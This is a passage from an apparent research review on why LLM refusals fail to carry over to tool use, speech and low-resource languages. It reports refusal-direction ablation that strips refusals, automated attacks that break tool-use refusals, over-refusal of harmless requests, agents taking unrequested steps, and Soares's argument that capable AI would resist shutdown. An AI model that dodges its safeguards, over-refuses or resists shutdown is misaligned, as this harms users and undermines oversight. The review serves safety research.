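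Yu and colleagues treat writing and acting as separate pathways, with safety training applied directly only to writing. This is close to mismatched generalization, extended from unfamiliar inputs to unfamiliar outputs. Wei and colleagues had already noted that safety training might not cover unusual output formats, including JSON, a structured text format that many tool calls use. Mismatched generalization can therefore fit cases where a model refuses in text but still makes the forbidden tool call more easily than shallow alignment can. However, it is a looser explanation because it doesn't specify what inside the model separates writing from acting.

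### Results that neither explanation predicts

Speech is a difficult case for mismatched generalization. If refusals learned in text fail on unfamiliar inputs, they should weaken when the user speaks, yet they hardly changed in the open-weight models tested in VoxSafeBench. GPT-4o lost much more of its reasoning ability in speech than of its safety, the reverse of what mismatched generalization predicts. Shallow alignment fits a little better, because the model can still begin its answer to a spoken request with a refusal. But shallow alignment concerns what happens once an answer begins, so it doesn't explain why the model would recognize a harmful request in speech.

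Adding a blank image to harmless but suspicious-sounding requests made Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuse far more of them. Mismatched generalization predicts the opposite, that an unfamiliar input will weaken refusals. Shallow alignment does not predict whether a blank image will make a refusal more likely. Developers may have trained some models to be especially careful with images, but they have not published enough about their data for others to check.

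The evidence from different languages for mismatched generalization is mixed. GPT-4's weak refusals in Zulu and Scots Gaelic in 2023 fit this explanation well. The small gaps between languages in most newer models would also fit if developers had since added more languages to their safety training. However, Grok gave harmful answers more often in English than in Bengali, which does not fit, since English is presumably the language its safety training covers best.

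A multimodal model may represent a spoken sentence much as it represents the written one, so speech may not be unfamiliar to it. This defense of mismatched generalization is plausible, but it makes the explanation hard to test, because whether refusals carry over or fail, the result can be explained afterward by calling the new surface similar to the training data or too different from it. To predict the result, researchers would need to measure that similarity inside the model before testing its refusals.

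## Arguments over whether safety is inherently harder to transfer

If mismatched generalization or shallow alignment causes the transfer gap, broader or deeper safety training should narrow it. Some researchers suspect that part of the gap would remain even then, because safe behaviour is harder to transfer than skill. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea mathematically and tests it experimentally. An older, more general argument concerns an AI system's goals.

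### How far the right action moves when the task changes

Developers cannot train an agent on every task it will get. How well it copes with a new task depends partly on how much the right action differs between similar tasks. The Lipschitz constant measures this. It is the largest ratio, over all pairs of tasks, between the change in the right action and the change in the task:

**Lip(f) = largest value of |f(q₁) − f(q₂)| / |q₁ − q₂|**

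Suppose each task is a single number q, and the agent has learned exactly what to do for q = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. A new task between these values is at most 0.05 away from one the agent knows. If the Lipschitz constant is 2, the right action for the new task is within 0.1 of a known action. If the constant is 20, it could be as far as 1.0 away, so the training narrows down the right action much less. To restore the same precision, the training tasks would have to be ten times as close together. If a task consists of d numbers instead of one, that means roughly 10^d times as many tasks.

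### The theorem

Slutzky and colleagues analyse a system whose state x changes step by step:

**next state = Ax + Bu + Dw**

Here u is the agent's action, w is a disturbance, and A, B and D are fixed matrices. The agent's loss at each step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The first term penalizes deviations of the state from zero, and the second penalizes effort. Q represents the task because it sets which deviations matter and by how much.

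A controller K turns the state into an action, u = Kx. For each task, K_unsafe(Q) is the controller with the lowest expected cost when disturbances are random and average zero. K_safe(Q) is the controller with the lowest worst-case cost when an adversary can choose any disturbances within a fixed total size. Safety in this theorem means robustness to disturbances.

In one dimension, standard formulas give both maps exactly. Let A be 0.25 and let B, D and R be 1, so that a deviation shrinks by three-quarters at each step without any control. If q rises from 0 to 0.1, K_unsafe moves from 0 to about −0.024 and K_safe moves from 0 to about −0.133. The ordinary controller can let most of a deviation fade, because later disturbances don't add to it on average. The robust controller must allow for an adversary who keeps pushing the same way, so it reacts more strongly as soon as deviations start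 to matter. The Lipschitz constant is about 0.27 for the ordinary controller's map and 1.33 for the robust controller's, a ratio of 5.

For systems of any size, the theorem gives a lower limit on this ratio:

**Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) × Lip(K_unsafe)**

The double bars denote the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when A and B have their strongest effects in the same direction and that direction also requires the least effort.

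The theorem has three conditions. First, deviations must fade fast enough on their own, which limits ‖A‖. Second, the matrices A, B and D must be symmetric and must commute with one another and with R, which lets the proof split the problem into separate one-dimensional ones. The third, milder condition rules out cases where A or D has no effect in the direction that determines α.

The multiplier grows without limit as ‖A‖ approaches zero, but it can also be less than 1, and then the theorem does not show that the safe map is steeper. In the one-dimensional example, the multiplier is 0.67, although the true ratio is 5. Slutzky and colleagues also estimated the ratio for random systems with four and eight dimensions and found that it was consistently above 1, even when the systems did not meet the theorem's conditions, so the pattern seems to hold beyond the cases the theorem covers.

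A larger Lipschitz constant does not make the safe map harder to learn everywhere. In the one-dimensional example, K_safe is steeper than K_unsafe at low values of q, but it is flat once q passes about 0.19 because it then cancels every deviation completely. K_unsafe keeps changing all the way to q = 1. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that the constant is only a stand-in for how well an agent generalizes, so their experiments are important.

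### Copying a safe teacher and an unsafe one

In each experiment, a student network learned to imitate a teacher that either took safety into account or ignored it. The researchers compared the student's actions with the teacher's on new examples of the training tasks and on tasks the student had never seen.

In one experiment, a simulated quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, had to fly to a target position. The unsafe teacher simply flew there. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and another had learned to withstand a force of up to 20% of the drone's weight in the worst direction. The students learned from flights to 30 targets and then had to reach 10 new ones. The table also gives results for ten-dimensional linear systems like those in the theorem. Each error is the squared error divided by the squared size of the teacher's action, multiplied by 10,000, so 100 means 1%.

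| Setting | Teacher | Error on seen tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Linear system | Unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids cubes | 0.6 | 145 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, withstands disturbances | 0.7 | 194 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.3 | 25 |

On new targets, the students of the safe teachers were typically off by 12% to 14% of the size of the teacher's action, compared with 5% for the student of the unsafe teacher, so their squared error was six to eight times as large. On familiar targets, all three students were off by less than 1%. Ordinary flying skill therefore also carried over imperfectly, but much better than safe flying.

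Missing information may explain the result for the cubes. The student received the drone's state and the target but not the cubes' locations, so it had to infer them from the flights it copied. If the direct route to a new target passed through a cube that no training flight had gone near, the student had no information about that cube. This does not explain the result for disturbances, where there were no hidden obstacles.

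In the experiment closest to a commercial agent, a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, learned from GPT-5.2 to create and update customer records in a simulated browser. The teacher, GPT-5.2, worked either with or without seven safety rules in its prompt. The rules required it, for example, to notify the user before saving personal data and to warn the user before entering a phone number with the wrong number of digits. The student trained on 24 kinds of task and was then tested on 6 others. When the teacher had no safety rules, the student's actions differed from the teacher's 15.8% of the time on familiar tasks and 16.9% on new ones. When the teacher had the rules, the figures were 16.5% and 25.9%.

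One would expect this pattern if safety were harder to transfer, but the scoring may exaggerate it. An action counted as correct only if its text matched the teacher's exactly, and the safe teacher's actions included written warnings, so a student that gave the right warning in different words would be marked wrong. The safe teacher took 2,673 actions to do the work that the unsafe teacher did in 2,349, which means the extra steps, presumably mostly warnings, made up about 12% of its actions. Much of the rise of about 9 points could come from these steps, and the error rates do not distinguish missing warnings from reworded ones.

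The student also never saw the safety rules and had to work them out from examples. A real product can state its rules in the system prompt, where safety reminders reduced divergence in all five models that Gupta and colleagues tested. Slutzky and colleagues suggest that agents need to represent tasks and safety in ways that simplify the relationship between the two. A written list of rules may already simplify it somewhat.

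### From linear control to refusals

The theorem is about new tasks, but a matched comparison keeps the task the same and changes the surface. When a model refuses a request in chat and then carries it out through a tool, the task is not new in the theorem's sense.

Refusing also has a simpler structure than controlling a drone. The right controller varies with Q, but the right response to a plainly harmful request is nearly always to decline, which should be easy to learn. Near the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, a small change to a chemistry question can change the right response from helping to refusing. However, Llama 3.1 8B refused far fewer of AgentHarm's explicitly malicious tasks through tools than in chat, which suggests that this sensitivity at the boundary is not the main cause of the transfer gap.

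The theory is more relevant where the safe action depends on the details of the task. The agent in Yu and colleagues' simulated bank, for example, had to check each transfer against the bank's rules. An agent that handles medical records may need different checks for a doctor, an insurer and a relative. Here, Slutzky and colleagues could be right that more training on a limited set of tasks will not be enough. However, they studied only agents that learn by imitation, and an agent that learns from the results of its own actions might generalize differently.

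### Whether capabilities generalize further than alignment

The older argument is about alignment, meaning whether a system aims at what its developers intend. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2022 that capabilities generalize further than alignment. He expects some AI system eventually to master subjects far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, without its alignment generalizing as far. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

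Soares argues that many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about thinking accurately and planning well, so systems tend to converge on similar skills, much as people who learn to add get the same sums. But these skills can serve almost any goal, and Soares sees no comparable force that pulls a system's goals towards the ones people want. He also expects greater skill to undermine some safety training. A system can usually achieve more if nobody shuts it down, so a capable one would have a reason to overcome its trained willingness to be switched off.

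His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it gave them appetites for food and sex rather than a desire to spread their genes. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they invented contraception instead of making reproduction their overriding goal. Their abilities carried over to the modern world much better than their "alignment" with natural selection.

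*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* objects that humanity's sudden rise in ability had causes specific to evolution. Natural selection changed genes very slowly, but it produced brains that could learn far more quickly within a lifetime. Developers' training changes an AI's network directly, so it need not create a similar gap in speed. Critics also dispute how far humans have drifted from the goals evolution gave them, since most people still want to eat well, stay healthy and raise children. The analogy shows that a split between capability and alignment is possible, but it gives little evidence of how likely one is, because it rests on a single example whose interpretation is disputed.

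### Whether anything corrects a mistaken goal

A better argument for Soares's position is that reality corrects mistaken beliefs but not mistaken goals. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of a model that wrongly learns in training that answers to logarithm problems almost always start with a 2. When the model relies on this rule in engineering work, its code fails or its simulated bridge behaves wrongly, so it can look for the mistake and stop using the rule.

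Training meant to make a model nice could instead teach it to seem nice and to make people dependent on it. The model may notice this, but the flaw will not make the bridges it designs collapse. Whether it tries to change depends on the values it already has.

The essay makes a similar point about training. General skill helps with almost any training task, so a badly designed task can still teach something useful. A model trained by mistake on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records may still end up knowing more than before. Mistakes matter more when teaching values. If the people rating a model's answers reward agreeableness more than sincerity, training will make the model agreeable.

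Developers do correct models' values by training on human judgements, and they can collect more whenever they find a fault. Progress may also be gradual enough for them to test each method on a slightly weaker system first. But raters can correct only what they notice, and their corrections end when training does, whereas a false belief can keep causing visible failures after deployment. This difficulty may mostly affect future models. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that people can still understand what current models are doing by reviewing their work directly.

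### Whether values are easier to learn than skills

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues the opposite. People write about their values constantly, so a model learns a lot about them in pretraining with almost no extra training. Judging an outcome is also easier than achieving it, just as checking a proof usually takes less work than finding one and young children know what they want long before they can get it. In training with human feedback, the part that scores answers is often a small addition to a large model. A system unsure whether an outcome is good can also assume it is bad, but uncertainty about how to do something has no such simple remedy.

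If Millidge is right, a model's values could cover actions it cannot yet carry out, just as a person can be firmly against making a dangerous virus without knowing how to make one.

Tests on different surfaces support the claim that judgement carries over well, but behaviour does not always follow that judgement. In tests by Ma and colleagues, agents carried out many tasks they could recognize as harmful, and Gemini 3 Flash leaked most of the spoken credentials it could identify as sensitive.

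Millidge's argument is only partly reassuring, because Soares is concerned with what a system aims at, not what it understands. Soares wrote in 2022 that a model's success in answering moral questions was not much evidence either way. Millidge concedes part of the point, admitting to not fully understanding how to instil values in a system. Millidge also warns that a system trained hard to score highly could exploit flaws in whatever does the scoring.

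Assuming the worst when in doubt also leads to over-refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, refused many more borderline requests when they came with a blank image. A model this cautious on every unfamiliar surface would be safer but much less useful.

A related argument for optimism is that alignment only has to direct knowledge the model already has, which should take far less training than acquiring it. The experiments by Guo and colleagues fit this argument well, since a few safety examples restored the refusals that harmless fine-tuning had removed. But the refusals had also been easy to remove, so how easily a model learns to refuse is weak evidence of how long it will keep refusing.

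The two sides disagree more about what current training produces than about values in general. Both could accept that a model with a robust wish to help people would apply it in many new situations. Pessimists doubt that training creates such a wish, or that the wish would survive in a system that keeps discovering new ideas and options for itself. Optimists answer that people will stay involved and can give new guidance as options appear, though this answer becomes weaker as people leave more of the work to AI systems.

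### What tests on different surfaces can add

Most tests on different surfaces measure refusals, so they are only indirect evidence in this debate. *Sharp Left Turn* stresses that Soares's claim is about the mechanisms that could separate capabilities from alignment, not just the observation that capabilities have generalized further so far. A gap in refusals between chat and tool use therefore does not confirm the claim. A model may make a forbidden tool call because it had too little safety training with tools, not because it is pursuing a goal of its own.

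Good results would not refute Soares either, because he expects systems to improve on measures of alignment before the sharp left turn. He admits that this is inconvenient, since people who doubt him now may see no convincing evidence until it is too late. For the same reason, existing tests give his prediction little support.

A model's refusal rate on one surface is weak evidence of why it refuses. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can do equally well on their training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently elsewhere. For example, one model might refuse to help with fraud because it has learned to avoid harming people, and another because the request looks like others it has learned to refuse. They could have the same refusal rate in chat but might have different rates on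 a surface where a request arrives in pieces through emails and tool results, because it no longer looks like the training examples.

If safety were inherently harder to transfer, one might expect the gap to grow as models become more capable. Test results so far are mixed and don't show a steadily widening gap in refusals. The gap between languages on Deng's requests has almost disappeared in most newer models. The gap between ordinary use and tool use grew from one version of Kimi to the next but shrank slightly for Gemini.

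Tests in which nobody asks for anything harmful give more direct evidence of what a system aims at. For example, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 impossible desktop tasks, and the model often took steps nobody had requested. Running matched versions of such tasks in chat, in code and on the desktop would show whether a model's own choices change with the surface. Training on insecure code changed a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. This is a reason to expect that some of these tendencies will carry over even where individual refusals do not.

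## What measurements inside models show about failed refusals

A refusal rate measures how often a model declines requests, but not why. When a model carries out a harmful request on a new surface, it may have failed to recognize the harm, or recognized it and complied anyway. The two failures look the same in the model's output but need different fixes. For example, a model that can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones in Amharic has to learn more about Amharic, while one that can only has to connect that knowledge to refusing. Researchers try to distinguish the two failures by studying a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

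### How researchers find a refusal direction

At each layer of a language model, every token has a list of thousands of numbers, which the next layer reads and updates. To find the refusal direction, researchers run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and record these numbers at one layer, just before the answer starts. They then subtract one average from the other:

**refusal direction = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts**

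Suppose an activation had only two numbers, which averaged (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the direction runs along the first number. A new prompt with the activation (4, 3) scores 4 along this direction, close to the harmful average of 5.

Researchers can read this score without affecting the model. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), for instance, uses it to look for the part of an agent's context that weakens refusals. But a score that rises and falls with refusals may not cause them. To test whether it does, researchers change the score while the model is running and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In the example, removing the direction turns (4, 3) into (0, 3).

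In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) removed and added a direction in the activations of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a candidate direction at every layer from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and kept the one that changed refusals most effectively with few side effects. Removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

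A single direction does not account for all refusal behavior. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests when run without its default system prompt, but only 22.6% when run with it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a distinct direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, and found that other components of refusal remained after removal.

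The method also mixes harmful content with the tendency to refuse, because models usually refuse the harmful prompts and answer the harmless ones. To check how much this matters, Gupta and colleagues computed another direction from harmful requests alone, comparing those a model refused with those it answered. The two directions had a cosine similarity between 0.69 and 0.86 (1 means they match and 0 means they are unrelated), so they overlap heavily but are not interchangeable.

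### The refusal signal when tools are available

Gupta and colleagues measured the refusal score just before each of five models responded. When tools were available, the average score on harmful requests fell in four of the models and hardly changed in Llama 3.1 70B. In all five, unsafe calls were more likely when the score was lower. They measured this link with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random unsafe run had a lower score than a random safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.86, which is good enough for a warning signal but too unreliable to block calls on its own.

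They then reset the score in each tool run to its value in the matching chat run. If the lower score alone caused the unsafe calls, this should have eliminated them. The table shows what share of the unsafe calls disappeared, and whether the model then made a safe call or none.

| Model | AUC | Unsafe calls reversed | Replaced by no call | Replaced by a safe call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.79 | 90% | 87% | 3% |
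| Command R 7B | 0.77 | 34% | 29% | 6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.81 | 24% | 15% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.76 | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.86 | 13% | 9% | 3% |

Gemma is the exception, but it made only about 39 unsafe calls in this test. Llama made unsafe calls on 61% of the prompts, about twice its rate in the main experiment, so its result may reflect slightly different behaviour.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the signal mainly controls whether a model acts, not how safely it acts. For a plainly harmful request, however, making no tool call is the right outcome. A more serious problem is that, in Mistral and Llama, strengthening the signal enough to eliminate nearly all unsafe calls also eliminated 87% to 90% of harmless ones. A smaller increase worked better in Mistral, cutting unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful requests without reducing harmless tool use.

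The choice of direction may have weakened these results. When Gupta and colleagues removed their direction in chat, refusals fell in three models but rose from 78% to 94% in Qwen and from 66% to 100% in Gemma. Arditi and colleagues had found that removing the direction reduced refusals. They had chosen each direction by its effect on behaviour, whereas Gupta and colleagues chose the layer where harmful and harmless prompts differed most, which was more than four-fifths of the way through every model. Only Command R's direction passed the earlier study's check for side effects. Removing it halved the model's refusals in chat, and restoring it reversed about a third of the unsafe calls. Command R's result is therefore the most trustworthy of the five, although it rests on only about 36 unsafe calls.

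### A higher threshold for refusing

Rodríguez and colleagues looked for the point at which refusal fails in eight open-weight models. They measured how the models represent harm internally, rather than refusal, because most of the models refused nearly every harmful request in chat, which left too few answered ones for comparison. A direction computed from chat prompts still separated harmful from harmless requests when tools were available, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.91, compared with 0.81 to 0.95 in chat. Most of the information about harm was therefore still present when the models had tools.

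The models responded differently to the same harm scores when they had tools. In chat, they refused even requests with fairly low scores. With tools, they mostly refused only requests above a certain score, and this threshold was higher than the one in chat for all eight models. Among the third of requests with the lowest harm scores, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat.

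A higher threshold would explain why restoring the signal does so little. Suppose a model refuses in chat when a request scores above 2, but with tools only when it scores above 6. If adding tools lowers a request's score from 5 to 3, resetting it to 5 still leaves it below 6. A higher threshold would also explain how Llama 3.1 70B could make unsafe calls without its refusal score falling. But the two studies measured different directions in mostly different models, so nobody has tested this link directly.

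The studies differ on whether the fall in the signal is meaningful. Rodríguez and colleagues found that adding tools moved activations along the harm direction no more than along random directions. Part of the fall that Gupta and colleagues measured may therefore come from the general shift in activations that any very different prompt causes.

Rodríguez and colleagues also found that models represent harm somewhat differently on the two surfaces. The harm directions for chat and for tools had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 to 0.71, although repeated estimates on the same surface nearly matched. In seven of the eight models, switching off the neurons most specific to one surface weakened the harm signal on that surface more than switching off the neurons most specific to the other. The test measured the harm signal, not refusals, so it doesn't show that the difference in neurons causes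 the gap in refusals.

Refusals with tools were also easier to break. The researchers took requests that a model refused both in chat and with tools, then ran an automated attack that made small changes to the text. Within 40 steps, the attack overcame all of Llama 3.1 70B's refusals with tools but none in chat.

One possible reason for the higher threshold is that an agent's instructions push the model towards acting. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports that the decision to call a tool has its own internal direction. The agent's setup makes a call likely by default, but the content of a request can suppress it. To refuse when it has tools, a model would then have to overcome a push towards acting that is absent in chat. Rodríguez and colleagues could not tell which stage of training creates the difference between the surfaces.

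### Whether models recognize harm in other languages

Early results suggested that a model uses much the same refusal direction in every language. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. Removing the direction computed from English prompts made models comply with far more harmful requests in every language where they normally refused. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well.

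If languages share a refusal direction, something else must explain why refusals fail in some of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful and harmless prompts lie closer together in a model's activations outside English, which weakens the refusal signal. But their measure of separation doesn't track refusals well. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German, even though its separation score was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22).

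In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto argue that models usually recognize the harm in low-resource-language requests that they fail to refuse. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 88% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 44% in low-resource ones. A direction computed from ten high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, with an AUC usually above 0.85. But harmful prompts in those languages scored lower on this direction, so fewer of them reached the range in which models refuse.

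Adding the refusal direction brought back many refusals. This alone is weak evidence that the models recognized harm, because adding the direction can make a model refuse anything. Aziz and colleagues therefore built a small classifier that uses the activations to add the direction when a prompt looks harmful and remove it otherwise. After calibration with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language, refusals of harmful requests rose from 44% to 67%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 10% to 13%. The models' activations therefore contained usable information about harm that normally had too little effect on their answers.

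The title overstates the result, because the remaining failures had different causes. In Gemma, 94% were harmful prompts that the classifier had misclassified as harmless, which looks more like a failure to recognize harm. In Qwen, 68% were prompts that the classifier had correctly classified as harmful but that the model still answered with the direction added.

### A conflicting result from African languages

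Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found very little connection between English refusals and harmful prompts in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. They computed a harmful-minus-harmless direction in each language and measured how much of the English direction it contained:

**retained share = (English direction · other language's direction) / (English direction · English direction)**

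The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. An identical direction would score 100%. For literal translations in Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language scored below 10%, and six of those were negative. The other, Swahili in Llama, scored 27%.

Aziz and colleagues also tested Llama and Qwen2.5 in Amharic and Swahili, and the two studies appear to conflict partly because they measured different things. AUC measures how often harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones, while the retained share measures how large the average gap between them is compared with English. If the gap is 10 in English and 1 in Amharic, the retained share is 10%, but the AUC in Amharic could still be close to 1 if scores vary little within each group.

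That cannot explain the negative results, where harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones. Differences in the prompts may explain some of these results. Aziz and colleagues compared harmful commands from attack benchmarks with everyday instructions, so style and subject could have helped separate the two groups. Oppong and colleagues based their prompts on a different collection of risky questions. They also used a direction derived from English alone and took their main measurements at a single layer.

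The mechanism behind English refusals can still work in another language even when the two languages' refusal directions look unrelated at one layer. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiments of Wang and colleagues on Qwen2.5 14B. At layer 30, where she measured the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost unrelated to it, but the two matched better at layers 35 to 40. Adding the English direction cut the model's compliance with harmful requests in Bashkir from 88% to 41%.

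Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and that models split Amharic into many small fragments, which could distort the measurements. They also suggest that the models understand the harmful prompts but fail to connect them to refusal, which is close to what Aziz and colleagues concluded. Oppong and colleagues infer understanding partly from the close match between directions for literal translations and for versions adapted to local culture. But they calculated both directions by subtracting the same average for safe prompts, which makes a match more likely. Aziz and colleagues have stronger evidence because their experiments changed what the models did.

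Whether a model internally distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones may also depend on how much training text it has in a language. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) paired every harmful prompt with a harmless one of the same structure and length, so that classifiers could not tell them apart by style. They trained a separate classifier for each of 18 languages on the internal activations of three models. In languages with a moderate amount of training text, such as Hindi and Turkish, the classifiers detected harm with an AUC of at least 0.85, even where the models often complied. In Yoruba and Zulu, accuracy fell close to chance in the later layers.

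Models may therefore fail to recognize harmful requests in the least-resourced languages. In the study by Aziz and colleagues, Qwen refused 44% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones in Yoruba, which fits this explanation. But the same study found that harm could still be detected inside models in its low-resource languages, including Yoruba. Running both methods on the closely matched prompts would show whether the choice of prompts explains the difference.

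### Refusals that speech models inherit from text

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, tested whether speech models with an attached audio encoder owe their refusals of spoken requests to the added audio parts or to the original text model. They measured how strongly each of five models leaned towards refusing in its first token:

**refusal margin = ln(probability of a refusal opening / probability of a compliant opening)**

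Before any change, Qwen2.5-Omni had an average margin of 6.85 on harmful requests, which corresponds to refusal openings being about 900 times as likely as compliant ones. Removing the direction at layer 16 of its text model lowered the margin by 7.10, to slightly below zero. Removing the equivalent direction where the audio enters the text model lowered it by only 0.013. In the other four models, the largest effects were also inside the text model.

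A direction computed from written prompts had 99% as much effect on spoken requests as one computed from speech. Foo and Lee conclude that refusal in these models depends mainly on the text model they were built on. This would help explain why refusals held up so well for spoken requests in the open-weight models that VoxSafeBench tested, and it supports the idea that speech is more familiar to a model than it seems. But every recording was a synthetic voice reading a written prompt, so the result provides little evidence about harm that only a speaker's tone or age reveals.

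Foo and Lee also show that information can be present at a layer without having much effect on the answer. At layer 8, harmful and harmless requests were almost perfectly separable, with an AUC of at least 0.997, but removing the direction there lowered the margin by only 0.10. This is a reason for caution about studies that only detect harm in activations, including part of the evidence from languages and tools.

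The wording of the harmless prompts also mattered here. Foo and Lee had generated them from templates, while the harmful ones were ordinary commands. When they switched to naturally worded harmless prompts, the effect at layer 16 shrank from 7.10 to 1.79. That was still far larger than the effect at layer 8, but much of the original effect may have come from the form of the prompts.

Changing the first token does not always change the whole answer. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but only 10% of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA2.5's. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 had a stronger initial tendency to refuse, which may partly explain the difference.

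### How far the results reach beyond small open models

The studies agree that, with tools and in many languages, a model's activations often indicate harm even when the model does not refuse. This fits the answers Ma and colleagues got when they asked agents directly about harm. The evidence on why the signal fails to produce a refusal is weaker, and the reason seems to vary between models.

Nearly all these experiments used models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the largest had 72 billion. Outside researchers cannot read or change the activations of closed models such as GPT-5.2 or Claude. Several closed models showed almost no gap between languages on Deng's requests, so an explanation of why Qwen2.5 7B complies in Amharic may not apply to them.

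The experiments on tools were also run with the models' reasoning modes off where possible. With reasoning on, a model could write out the possible harm before making a tool call, which might strengthen its refusals or give it more chances to generate reasons not to refuse.

Differences in design may matter too. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b sends each token through only some parts of its network, as many larger models do. Like the other models Rodríguez and colleagues tested, it refused less often when it had tools, but their findings about neurons did not apply to it.

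Developers could run these tests on their own models by comparing harm scores and refusal thresholds in chat with those during tool use, then changing the signal to see whether refusals return. Such measurements are practical on a leading model, since Anthropic already reads internal activations for the cybersecurity filter on Fable 5.1.

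## Training experiments on making safety carry over

If a model can detect harm on a new surface but does not refuse there, more training might link detection to refusal. Researchers test this by training a model on one surface and measuring its behaviour on another that the training did not cover. Results range from almost complete carry-over to none.

The earliest experiments were encouraging. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow instructions, using almost entirely English examples. Ouyang and colleagues reported that it also followed instructions in other languages, although it sometimes replied in English. Following instructions is closer to a skill than to a safety mitigation, so this was only indirect evidence about whether safety carries over.

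In *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used direct preference optimization with only English examples to steer a small multilingual model away from toxic text. The probability that the model would continue a prompt with toxic text fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages. The model only had to continue text, so the experiment did not test whether it would refuse a request.

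### Text refusals tested with a retrieval tool

In a pilot published in October 2026, Nawal and colleagues tested whether training on written refusals also reduces harmful tool calls. They trained seven open-weight models on 80 harmful requests, each answered with one of eight short refusals, and 80 harmless instructions with ordinary answers. None of the examples involved a tool. They then repeated their web-retrieval test with 296 harmful requests that were not in the training data and a matching set of harmless ones. The table shows how often each model called the tool.

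| Model | Harmful requests, before training | Harmful requests, after | Harmless requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

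In the first three models, the rate of harmful tool calls fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, and the models still called the tool for nearly all the harmless requests. The training broke tool use in three others. Granite and Mistral 7B stopped calling the tool, so they would have scored as perfectly safe on a test with only harmful requests. Qwen began to repeat the tokens that start a tool call. Llama 3.2 3B made far fewer harmful calls, but it also failed to call the tool for about a fifth of the harmless requests.

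All seven models were trained only once, with the same settings. Gentler settings might have preserved tool use in the models that lost it, so their results don't rule out refusals carrying over in those models.

An experiment on the models' activations may explain why the benefit varied. Before the training, Nawal and colleagues shifted each model's activations along its direction for written refusals. Compared with a random shift of the same size, this reduced tool calls by 71 points in Mistral Nemo, 33 in Hermes 3 and 6 in Llama 3.1 8B, but increased them by 12 points in Qwen. The three models where calls fell ranked in the same order for their later gains from training. Refusal training may therefore carry over to tools best in models where written refusals and tool calls already depend on much the same signal. Four models are too few to establish this, especially since the researchers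 chose the size of the shift separately for each one.

The pilot's results also leave out how often the trained models refused in plain chat, so the size of the remaining transfer gap is unknown. Llama 3.1 8B's 50.7% rate of harmful calls would mean a large gap if the model refused 90% of the harmful requests in chat, but almost no gap if it refused only half of them.

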